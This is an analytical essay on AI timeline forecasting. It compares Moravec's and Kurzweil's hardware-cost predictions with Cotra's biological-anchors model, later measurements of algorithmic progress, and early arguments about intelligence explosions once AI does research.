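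Grace used Moravec's own estimate of the brain's computing power but got an earlier date than he did, because she thought somebody would build an AI once the hardware cost $1 million rather than wait for the price to fall to $1,000. A machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years is worth roughly $1 million.

The same calculation can be repeated for 2026. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at peak, and rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October. At that price, Moravec's full 10¹⁴ operations a second cost about 27 cents an hour. Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ needed 20 chips and cost about $55 an hour, less than many professionals charge. Kurzweil was far too optimistic about how much computing $1,000 would buy, but a company can now rent his brain-equivalent at a price it might be willing to pay.

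If Moravec's brain figure is right, the hardware to run a human-level AI has been cheaper than a well-paid person for about 17 years. By Grace's reasoning, that rules out the simplest version of Moravec's thesis, that capable programs appear within a year or two of affordable hardware.

How much more it rules out depends on the brain estimate. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough, the hardware cost $100 an hour to rent in 2015, so the delay shrinks to about 11 years. At Kurzweil's figure, the price fell below $100 an hour much more recently, so there is little delay. A late arrival can mean that the software was hard or that the brain estimate was too low, and we can't tell which from the rental price.

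A person with $3 an hour to spend in 2015 could not have had today's AI, because researchers did not publish the transformer until 2017 and the rental price leaves out the cost of training.

### The ability score

By late 2026 AI had passed the best human results on some of the hardest mental work. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But AI could not yet replace people in all desk work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

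Moravec's forecast of 2028 and Kurzweil's of 2029 could still prove right, and neither looks foolish. The fairest comparison is with other people's expectations. In 1998 Moravec wrote that many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within decades and found a few centuries more believable. Even in 2020, Cotra's much more elaborate forecast gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

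An accurate date is only weak evidence for the method behind it, though. If a computer passes Kurzweil's test in 2029, $1,000 will probably still buy only about a 45th of the computing he thought a brain needed, so he would be right about the date despite being badly wrong about the hardware forecast he partly based it on.

### Lizards, mice and mathematicians

Moravec also predicted the order in which abilities would arrive, which provides another test of his forecasts. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected robots to repeat the evolution of animal minds at about one stage per decade. His 1999 article gives the computing power for each stage.

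| Stage | Dates given in 1991 | Computing power | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2000–2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Simple chores, exactly as programmed |
| Mouse | 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Learn from success and failure |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS | Rehearse tasks in a simulation first |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS | Reason about the world |

Moravec expected the lizard stage to arrive by 2010, with robots as big as people that owners could program for "almost any simple chore", such as dusting or taking out the garbage. No such robot was on sale in 2010, or in the early 2020s, when language models began writing competent essays and computer code. He also expected small robot vacuum cleaners that mapped the rooms they cleaned, and gave 2005 as the date. Robot vacuums reached homes before then, but the early ones didn't map rooms.

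Lack of computing power doesn't explain why the housework robot is missing, since by Moravec's own figures a home computer had twice the power of a lizard by 2009. Moravec had said it would count against him if robots still lacked particular animal or human skills after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. He set no deadline, so the missing robot doesn't refute him. But in robotics, his own field, the ability did not promptly follow the hardware.

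Learning from reward and practising in simulation did become important methods, but software could use them without a body, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go by playing against itself.

The success of AI in mathematics fits another of Moravec's predictions better. In 1991 Moravec argued that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, because seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years and rational thought over perhaps 100,000. His 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape that computers slowly flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He thought the water had already reached the foothills. In 1996 a program called EQP had run for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to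 prove for sixty years.

Moravec put reasoning last in his robot timetable because he expected ordinary AI research to perfect it separately, while robots built up an organised model of the physical world for it to use. Without such a model, he thought, programs would have no common sense, and a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

Language models acquired a good deal of common sense from text, and could hold a conversation long before robots could tidy a kitchen. Moravec was right that mathematics would come before housework, but wrong that machines would need to master the physical world before they could reason broadly about it. In the preface to his 1998 book, he guessed that his timetable was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run", which fits fairly well, since it was too bold about household robots and too timid about mathematics.

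Kurzweil came closer on the role of text. In 2001 he predicted that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. He still thought the most compelling way to get the software was to scan a human brain and copy its design, which is not how developers made the language models of 2026. Text was probably decisive because the internet held so much of it. Nobody had a comparable record of hands doing chores, and a graph of computing prices doesn't show that difference in available data.

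## Adding training cost, spending and algorithms

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the price of a computer that would run a human-level AI. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train one, which takes far more computation. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to share the work widely because it might contain errors and its conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's view. The report became very influential anyway. When Epoch AI reviewed AI forecasts, its team found Cotra's the most compelling of those that derive a date from the causes of AI progress.

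Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed one developer would produce it in a single enormous training run. She thought it might well come from many systems working together instead, but a single run is much easier to price.

Yudkowsky complained that forecasters like Moravec could graph the computation available but not the computation required. Cotra put numbers on both:

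computation affordable in year t = spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar

computation required in year t = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020

The forecast date is the first year in which the affordable amount of computation reaches the required amount. Price-performance is one of three growing quantities in this forecast, whereas Moravec's version depended almost entirely on it.

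### Six guesses at the requirement

Nobody knew how much computation the methods of 2020 would need, so Cotra made six estimates by analogy with biology and called them anchors. Scott Alexander gives the arithmetic in round numbers on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

The lowest anchor is the about 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs while growing up. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If 10²⁴ were enough, developers would have reached human-level AI within their next model or two.

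Three anchors apply what researchers know about training neural networks. Cotra guessed that an artificial system would need ten times the brain's speed, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, after comparing engineered things with their natural counterparts and AI programs with animals. (DeepMind's StarCraft program came out level with a honeybee.) At about ten operations a second for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a network, such a system would have 10¹⁵ parameters. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹. Scaling laws then suggest a training cost of:

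10³⁰ × H operations

H stands for the "horizon", which is how long the system must act before it can learn whether it acted well. A program that can learn to write books by practising sentences needs only a short horizon, but training costs far more if the program must finish each book before anyone can judge the result. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each step multiplies the cost by a thousand.

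The genome anchor starts from the fact that evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through brains. Genomes are much smaller, and each one grew into a brain. Cotra treated the roughly 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes of human DNA as parameters, combined them with a long horizon, and got about 10³³. Alexander was unconvinced, since one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours and much human DNA has nothing to do with thinking. Each candidate genome must also grow into a brain before anyone can test it, which evolution had time for.

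The highest anchor counts all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ operations a second = 10⁴¹ operations

This estimate treats every animal as a nematode worm, since the other animals are too few to change the total. It makes sense only as an extreme upper bound, because evolution mostly selected for things other than human intelligence.

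| Anchor | Round-number estimate | Median Cotra used for 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime learning | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she judged it to be, and the weights add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI, she kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

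The round-number estimates span 17 powers of ten, but the waiting time is not very sensitive to the target. It is even less sensitive here than in Moravec's version, because three quantities are growing at once, so each power of ten takes less time to cover.

### From a requirement to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest run to rise from a little over $1 million to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of national output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, depending on the anchor.

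If training at the horizon of hours takes roughly 10³³ operations, and better algorithms halve that requirement every two years, it would fall to 1.4 × 10³⁰ by 2039. The largest run would then cost $128 billion, and a dollar would buy 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the developer could afford 2.5 × 10³⁰. The developer could first afford the required operations in about 2038.

Cotra's own median for that anchor was thirty times higher, and some other anchors were higher still. Combining all the anchors, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

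Alexander tested the model in 2022 by changing several inputs at once. He shifted weight towards the lifetime anchor, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of output, slowed economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 18 months. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but this understates the forecast's sensitivity to its inputs, because faster algorithms pulled the date forward while slower spending growth and a slower fall in chip prices pushed it back. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports that a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs, spending and algorithms.

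### What has grown since 2020

By early 2026, a median in the 2050s looked much too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Alexander, 2026) says the dates now under discussion range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and notes that Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040 by 2022. To find the mistake, Alexander used a comparison that John Crox made in 2025. Crox had taken a successor to Cotra's model, by her colleague Tom Davidson, and replaced its growth rates with measurements from Epoch AI.

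The quantity to compare is effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year when it was near 200%. They made a smaller error by not accounting for developers lengthening their training runs.

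The 3.6 must be an average, because on Cotra's assumptions effective compute grows about sevenfold a year until 2025, while spending rises rapidly, and about 2.5-fold a year after that. Crox gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original model. So Cotra's spending forecast has done well so far, but figures up to 2025 can't show whether she was right to expect a sharp slowdown from then on.

Still, algorithms alone make a large difference. In the example above, raising their progress to threefold a year and changing nothing else moves the crossing point from 2038 to 2030. This supports Alexander's claim that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to present expectations, but only without Cotra's limit on how far algorithms could ever improve. For this anchor, the limit was a factor of a thousand, which progress at threefold a year would reach in a little over six years.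 With the limit in place, the crossing point moves only to about 2037, so a forecaster in 2020 would have had to get both the rate and the limit right.

#### How much cheaper chips contributed

The causes of growth multiply each other, so each one's share has to be measured by the number of doublings it contributes. Epoch AI estimates that physical training compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.0. If price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year, the rest of the growth in physical compute must come from bigger budgets and longer runs.

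| Cause | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 1.4–1.5× | 0.49–0.58 | 14–17% |
| More spending and longer training runs | 2.4–2.6× | 1.3–1.4 | 37–40% |
| Better algorithms | 3.0× | 1.6 | 46% |
| Effective compute | 10.7× | 3.4 | 100% |

A forecast that extended only chip prices from 2020 would have captured about a sixth or a seventh of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. At the recent doubling time of 1.7 years, price-performance takes 34 years to close a millionfold gap. Effective compute, growing 10.7 times a year, closes it in less than six years. The other causes of that growth would have closed it in about seven years even if chips had stopped getting cheaper.

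That makes Moravec's method a poor guide to the 2020s, but the shares will change because spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. By Alexander's figures, 1% of American output was about $200 billion in 2022, and a budget of $1 billion in 2025 would reach that amount in about 2031 at that rate. Crox likewise thought that physical compute could keep up its pace only until around 2030. Once budgets grow no faster than the economy, cheaper computation would supply about a quarter of the remaining growth if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and more if they slowed down. A price trend would therefore forecast better after the investment boom than during it.

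#### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives human-level AI in 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. But Crox made two changes, and the faster growth rates account for only part of the shift. On their own, they moved the date for AI that could do all the work in the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

The second change lowered the computation required for full automation from 10³⁶ operations, the figure Davidson's model had started with, to 2 × 10³². Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and settled on 2.5%. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, so Crox calculated the new requirement by scaling up from the size of the 2024 systems. The two changes together gave a date of late 2028. The published figure of 2030 is the mean of a range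 from 2026, in an aggressive scenario, to 2035.

This is a sensible way to update. It improves on Cotra's in one respect, because it measures the remaining distance from what AI can already do rather than from a worm or a genome. But 2.5% is a guess, and Crox says it is hard to ground in data. Part of the correction is also an opinion about current AI, so the corrected model's agreement with current opinion is weaker evidence than it appears. In the aggressive scenario, AI does every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

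### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation older and newer programs need to reach the same score. The result depends a good deal on which score and programs they choose.

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019. They stopped training each one when it became as accurate as AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation required halved about every 16 months.

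She then lowered the rate for two reasons. Researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, but nobody could work directly on the cost of training a transformative model, because no such model existed. Such a model might also need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. Both worries were reasonable, but adjusting for them made her estimate less accurate. Even the unadjusted rate, a halving every 16 months or a gain of 68% a year, was too low. Alexander attributes this to AlexNet's level being an easy target by 2019. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and advancing the frontier of AI is a hard task.

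The figure of threefold a year comes from a different method. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the published results of many language models from 2012 to 2023, relating how well each one predicted text to its size, the amount of its training data and its date. Epoch AI attributed any improvement that size and data couldn't explain to better algorithms. It estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year.

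One difficulty is that newer models are nearly always bigger, so the effect of the date is hard to separate from the effect of size. The other is that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) explains how this can make growth in scale look like algorithmic progress. If the transformer's advantage were ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, Epoch AI's method would record a tenfold algorithmic gain, or 39% a year, even if nobody had improved an algorithm in between.

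#### How much is left

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and says he has no experience of training language models, tried to count the improvements one by one. The transformer and the 2022 correction to the scaling laws both mattered enormously. He estimates that other changes to the core learning method gave less than a tenfold gain between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year.

That is the rate Cotra assumed. Her assumption is badly wrong if "algorithmic progress" means everything that gets more out of each dollar of computation at the frontier, and about right if it means new learning methods whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. Her model needed the first quantity, so the forecast does contain an error, though a stranger one than misjudging how inventive researchers are.

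Byrnes's count is open to challenge. A commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them, the training method Muon, doubles efficiency on its own. Gundlach replied that the team had deliberately stopped at mid-2023 to account for Epoch AI's estimate, which covers the same years. After comments like these, Byrnes raised his own figure from between three and five times to ten times.

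Anson Ho, the first author of Epoch AI's study, also replied. According to Byrnes, Ho had some quibbles but accepted the main point about how the method treats gains that depend on scale. Ho also asked whether the experiments had been too small to detect all the benefits. This is a fair worry, because cost limits every experiment of this type. A study that Epoch AI published covered only algorithms that kept reappearing in successive models and that the researchers could afford to test. These did not include a full "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word, which Byrnes credits with a twofold or threefold gain.

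Company insiders give higher numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic gains were worth about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would come to 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds implausible, though Amodei may have meant only the recent rate. Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the extra traffic between them cuts the share of their peak speed it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then get back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone measuring its growth in chips has already counted that gain. Published figures are consistent with this, since the share of peak speed used in large training runs stayed between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2024, despite years of hard work to raise it.

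#### One cheap model

A small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy provides a check on these estimates. GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. Karpathy's "nanochat" costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months.

Byrnes suggests one way to split the saving: sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering that suits the program to its chips, and eightfold from better training text. These are guesses, chosen to multiply to the right total. On that split, cheaper hardware supplied 28% of the saving. The share is higher than in the earlier table because the task is fixed, so growing budgets don't contribute. Everything other than hardware made training about 1.9 times cheaper each year, which is well above Cotra's assumption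 but well below threefold. Much of the gain came from people choosing better text, and whether that counts as an algorithm is a matter of judgment.

#### The price of an answer

Buyers of AI mostly care about what it costs to run, as Moravec did. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, matched the prices of language models between April 2024 and November 2025 with their scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming. They then fitted an equation of this form:

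log(price of running the test) = a + b × (score, on a stretched scale) + c × date

The number c measures how quickly the price falls for a given score. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, prices fell five- to tenfold a year. Chips that give 49% more computation per dollar each year would explain only 17% to 25% of that fall.

To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone may run these models, so competition keeps profit margins low, and shrinking margins can explain little of the fall in prices. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

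One study measured the cost of training and the other the cost of use, so this result doesn't confirm Epoch AI's threefold figure, although the two look similar. Byrnes thinks the fall in the cost of use is mostly due to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on them, and a cheap model reaches a score that used to require an expensive one. If so, part of the fall in running costs depends on someone first paying for a bigger model.

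The rate also varies widely with difficulty. On a test of graduate-level science, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model rose between three- and 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and produced longer chains of reasoning. About half of the progress on the science test coincided with higher spending per question. A new ability can therefore cost more than most people would pay at first and become cheap within a year or two, much faster than one would expect from the trend in chip prices.

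### When gains depend on scale

Effective compute multiplies computation C by algorithmic efficiency A, which treats hardware and algorithms as separate factors. If the algorithmic gains depend on scale, A rises when C does, and the two are no longer separate causes.

Byrnes's example shows the size of the effect. Physical training compute that grows 3.6-fold a year increases nearly 8,000-fold in seven years. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold over the same range, efficiency rises roughly as C to the power 0.26 and effective compute as C to the power 1.26, where C is physical compute. Each doubling of physical compute then produces about 1.26 doublings of effective compute. Some of the credit therefore moves from algorithms to the sources of growth in physical compute, and the share due to cheaper chips rises from 14–17% to about a fifth.

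Even if all the measured algorithmic progress was really due to greater scale, cheaper chips would account for only 26% to 32% of the growth, and larger budgets and longer runs for the rest. The dispute over algorithms is far from settled, but however it is resolved, most of the growth since 2020 came from factors not reflected in chip prices, so a forecast can't rely on price alone.

The dispute matters more for future progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of scale, they will keep doing so after budgets stop growing. If much of the gain comes from scale, that part will shrink as growth in computing slows, so the two biggest contributions to effective compute will shrink together. This second possibility lends some support to Shulman's argument that cheap computation is behind many software gains.

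### The critics, six years on

The odd anchors drew the most ridicule but affected the forecast least, because the extreme ones roughly cancel out. Alexander finds that keeping only the human brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates. He also rules out the shortest horizon, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative.

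That last step is premature, because the tests he relies on measure how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how long a system waits for feedback during training. A model trained with short waits for feedback may still manage long tasks. Computation also hasn't clearly reached the level that anchor requires. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ operations, growth of 10.7 times a year gives about 10²⁹ effective operations by 2026, short of the 10³⁰ in the anchor's round-number version.

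Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that the whole model amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander never found this convincing. He argued that every forecast assumes no disaster will interrupt it, and that the model is still useful for estimating when there will be enough computation. He also thinks that human-level AI is on course to arrive before Moore's law ends, so the assumption hardly mattered.

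But Nostalgebraist had also said, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms depended on a single paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander calls him "spiritually correct" because a model with many parts can depend on one or two of them. The breakdown of growth supports that verdict, since algorithms accounted for nearly half of the growth and chip prices, Nostalgebraist's main target, for about a sixth.

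Yudkowsky rejected the method outright in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Besides the 20-watt objection, he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Aeroplanes were impossible to build in 1900 and easy to build in 1920, a change that no steady rate of improvement in earlier machines describes. Alexander answers that no such new approach had appeared by early 2026. He sees one relevant change in the trend, around 2024, when developers began to let models reason at length before answering, but he judges it too small to count as a new paradigm.

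This verdict depends on how one classifies the change. Training models to reason made advanced mathematics and long programming tasks possible for them, and Byrnes puts it among the advances that "efficiency" doesn't really capture. Someone who thinks that a model without such training could not have done these things at any size can fairly say that Yudkowsky's break did happen and that the graphs were too coarse to show it. Others would reply that the training is an efficiency gain, because a smaller model with it matches a bigger one without it. The data don't show which description is better.

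Alexander credits Yudkowsky with being right about the date. Yudkowsky had argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably find them before then. He therefore expected AI to come sooner than Cotra said, either because deep learning succeeded early or because something replaced it. Alexander thinks the first is happening.

Another of Yudkowsky's objections is harder to dismiss. Years earlier, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought more likely and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same model can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, people don't admit that they start with an intuition and choose inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working through the model had changed his intuitions.

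Both can be right. The model needs a string of judgements to produce a date, and with the judgements made in 2020 it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. One reason, identified in 2022 by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, is that Cotra entered the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in chip prices as single numbers, although she gave the requirement a wide range. Using ranges for the growth rates would have widened the forecast and shown how much it depended on them. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she expected.

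Cotra also assumed that computing prices and algorithms would improve at steady rates, no matter who did the research. This assumption has been tested less. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, made both rates depend on research effort, some of which AI systems could supply.

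## What happens to the trend when AI does the research

Cotra's model stops once somebody can afford to train a transformative AI, so it depends on steady rates of progress only until then. Kurzweil's charts continue for decades afterwards. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) calculated that $1,000 would buy one human brain's worth of computing in about 2023 and ten billion brains' worth, enough for the whole human race, in about 2049. He therefore extended a trend from human-designed machines through 26 years in which machines could do the design work.

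### Yudkowsky's question to Kurzweil

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recounts an exchange with Kurzweil at a talk, which he tentatively dates to 2004. He asked why Moore's law, meaning here the growth of computing power in general, should stay on the same track for thirty years after human-equivalent AI arrives. Faster chips would make the AIs think faster, and AIs that think thousands of times faster than people could spend thousands of years of their own time working on new chips. Kurzweil replied that faster research by AIs "is exactly what will enable Moore's Law to continue on track". Yudkowsky didn't argue, but he thought that human thinking produces Moore's law, so nobody should expect the law to stay the same once something much faster does the thinking.

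Yudkowsky is the only source for this story, and his two versions differ. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) dated the exchange to 2001 and was more generous to Kurzweil, noting that he was answering on the spot and might have changed his mind since. In this version, Kurzweil seemed to mean that the difficulty of improving chips would grow at the same rate as AIs' ability to improve them.

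For Kurzweil's curve to hold once AIs do the research, chips would have to become much harder to improve. The doubling time on the curve shortens only from about 11 months in 2023 to 8 months in 2049. By about 2031, $1,000 would buy a thousand brains' worth of computing. If someone used it to run one AI researcher at a thousand times human speed, that researcher would have about 800 years of thinking time during each doubling. Human engineers needed about one year per doubling when Kurzweil drew the curve. Yudkowsky grants that chips could suddenly become much harder to improve, but sees no reason why this should happen just as AIs start doing the research.

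Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent in the 2013 paper answers that the measured curve is the safer guide, because people have measured chip speeds for decades and nobody has measured "difficulty". This argument takes the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases instead of from a theory of the case at hand. Yudkowsky's own position resembles the Lucas critique in economics, which warns that a statistical pattern may break down when the behaviour behind it changes. He asks the opponent whether minds running a million times as fast as ours would still take 18 months to produce their next generation of chips. Such minds would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

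The example is good evidence that the old trend would break, though it doesn't tell a forecaster what would replace it.

### Better, more numerous and faster researchers

The idea that machines could speed up their own improvement is much older than this exchange. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument concerns the quality of the machine's thinking and does not depend on faster chips.

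The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if there were simply more researchers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, costs would halve every two years. A fixed budget would then buy more artificial scientists each year, which would bring costs down faster again. He wrote this as two equations:

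dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and x is the computing that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the budget, measured by how much of the original community's capacity one year's spending buys at the starting price. A is set to 0.173, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

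The c² term makes growth accelerate so strongly that c becomes infinite after a finite time, whatever the budget. Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. At his rate of progress, that cost would fall to $100 million by 2025. With $10 million a year spent on the machines from then on, c would become infinite 11 years later, in about 2036. With ten times the budget it would take between four and five years, and with a tenth of the budget between 21 and 22.

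Solomonoff expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, not an infinite number of researchers. He noted that when an infinity turns up in science, the equations have usually stopped being valid. In an afterthought he added that a machine with n times the capacity of a human brain should do far more than n times the science, because its parts could share everything they knew, while two scientists share ideas slowly, through speech.

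In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge relied largely on the steady improvement of hardware to predict greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He expected a break in the price trend after that, with progress becoming "much more rapid" once that intelligence was driving it. Vinge used the trend more consistently than Kurzweil did, because he stopped relying on it at the point where people would stop producing it.

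In a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience them. Two years after AIs match people, their speed doubles. Their next two years of work take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings occur within four years of AIs matching people.

When a version of this argument appeared on a mailing list, Eugene Leitl (1996) rejected its starting assumption in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He thought that chip progress had already begun to saturate and would come in jumps, that memory bandwidth was hardly rising, and that bloated software was using up the gains. He was wrong about saturation but right that memory bandwidth was lagging.

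Yudkowsky himself soon played the argument down. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) called it an illustration of positive feedback and said it was not a plausible situation. He saw no justification for assuming endless doublings or AIs with exactly human abilities. He meant the argument as a minimum case, because it left out any increase in intelligence. The essay also predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he abandoned when he later marked the essay obsolete.

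In April 1998, David Villa suggested to Moravec that if $20 million of hardware came close to human-level intelligence, $30 or $40 million might go beyond it, and the process would then "bootstrap" its way to cheap and very powerful minds. Moravec replied that extra money buys only a proportional increase in computing power, while waiting brings an exponential one, so he would rather work patiently towards AI in about 2020 than campaign for a crash programme that might save a few years. He was assuming that computing would improve at the same pace with or without such an AI, which Villa had questioned.

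In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reserved "intelligence explosion" for Good's argument, called Yudkowsky's a "speed explosion", and suggested "population explosion" for Solomonoff's growing numbers. Intelligence and speed could each explode without the other. For instance, a program that copies a human brain would think faster on faster chips, but copying the brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent. If the two explosions combine, and each generation takes two years of its own time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four calendar years.

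Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, gives reasons for separating the number of researchers, how long they work, and how well they think. A hundred researchers working for a hundred years can achieve things that ten thousand can't in one year, because discoveries build on each other. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, but four years of a chimpanzee's thinking will not produce what a person can do in one. A forecast that counts AI researchers as extra people may therefore be too high if the work can't be divided, or too low if the AIs think better than people do.

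Good's argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first generation gained 10% and each later gain were half the one before, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it started. Chalmers thought the thesis plausible over a limited range, which would be enough for a large rise in intelligence.

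Chalmers also thought that software was the main obstacle to AI, which made hardware trends a poor guide to when it would arrive. Someone could therefore expect an intelligence explosion and still reject Moravec's forecast. He pointed out that a system well below human level overall could start the explosion if it were good enough at improving itself or designing successors. The trend would then accelerate before human-level AI arrived, and a forecast from past prices would give too late a date.

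### A model that reaches infinity

Yudkowsky's 2008 post turns the speed argument into an equation. In a world of human researchers, he writes the speed of computers, s, as

s = e^t

where t is calendar time. People think at a constant speed, so the historical record fits two hypotheses equally well. Progress might depend on the passage of calendar time, or on the amount of time that researchers have spent thinking, experimenting and building. A chart of past chip speeds can't tell these apart, but Yudkowsky preferred the second because researchers are the ones who improve the chips.

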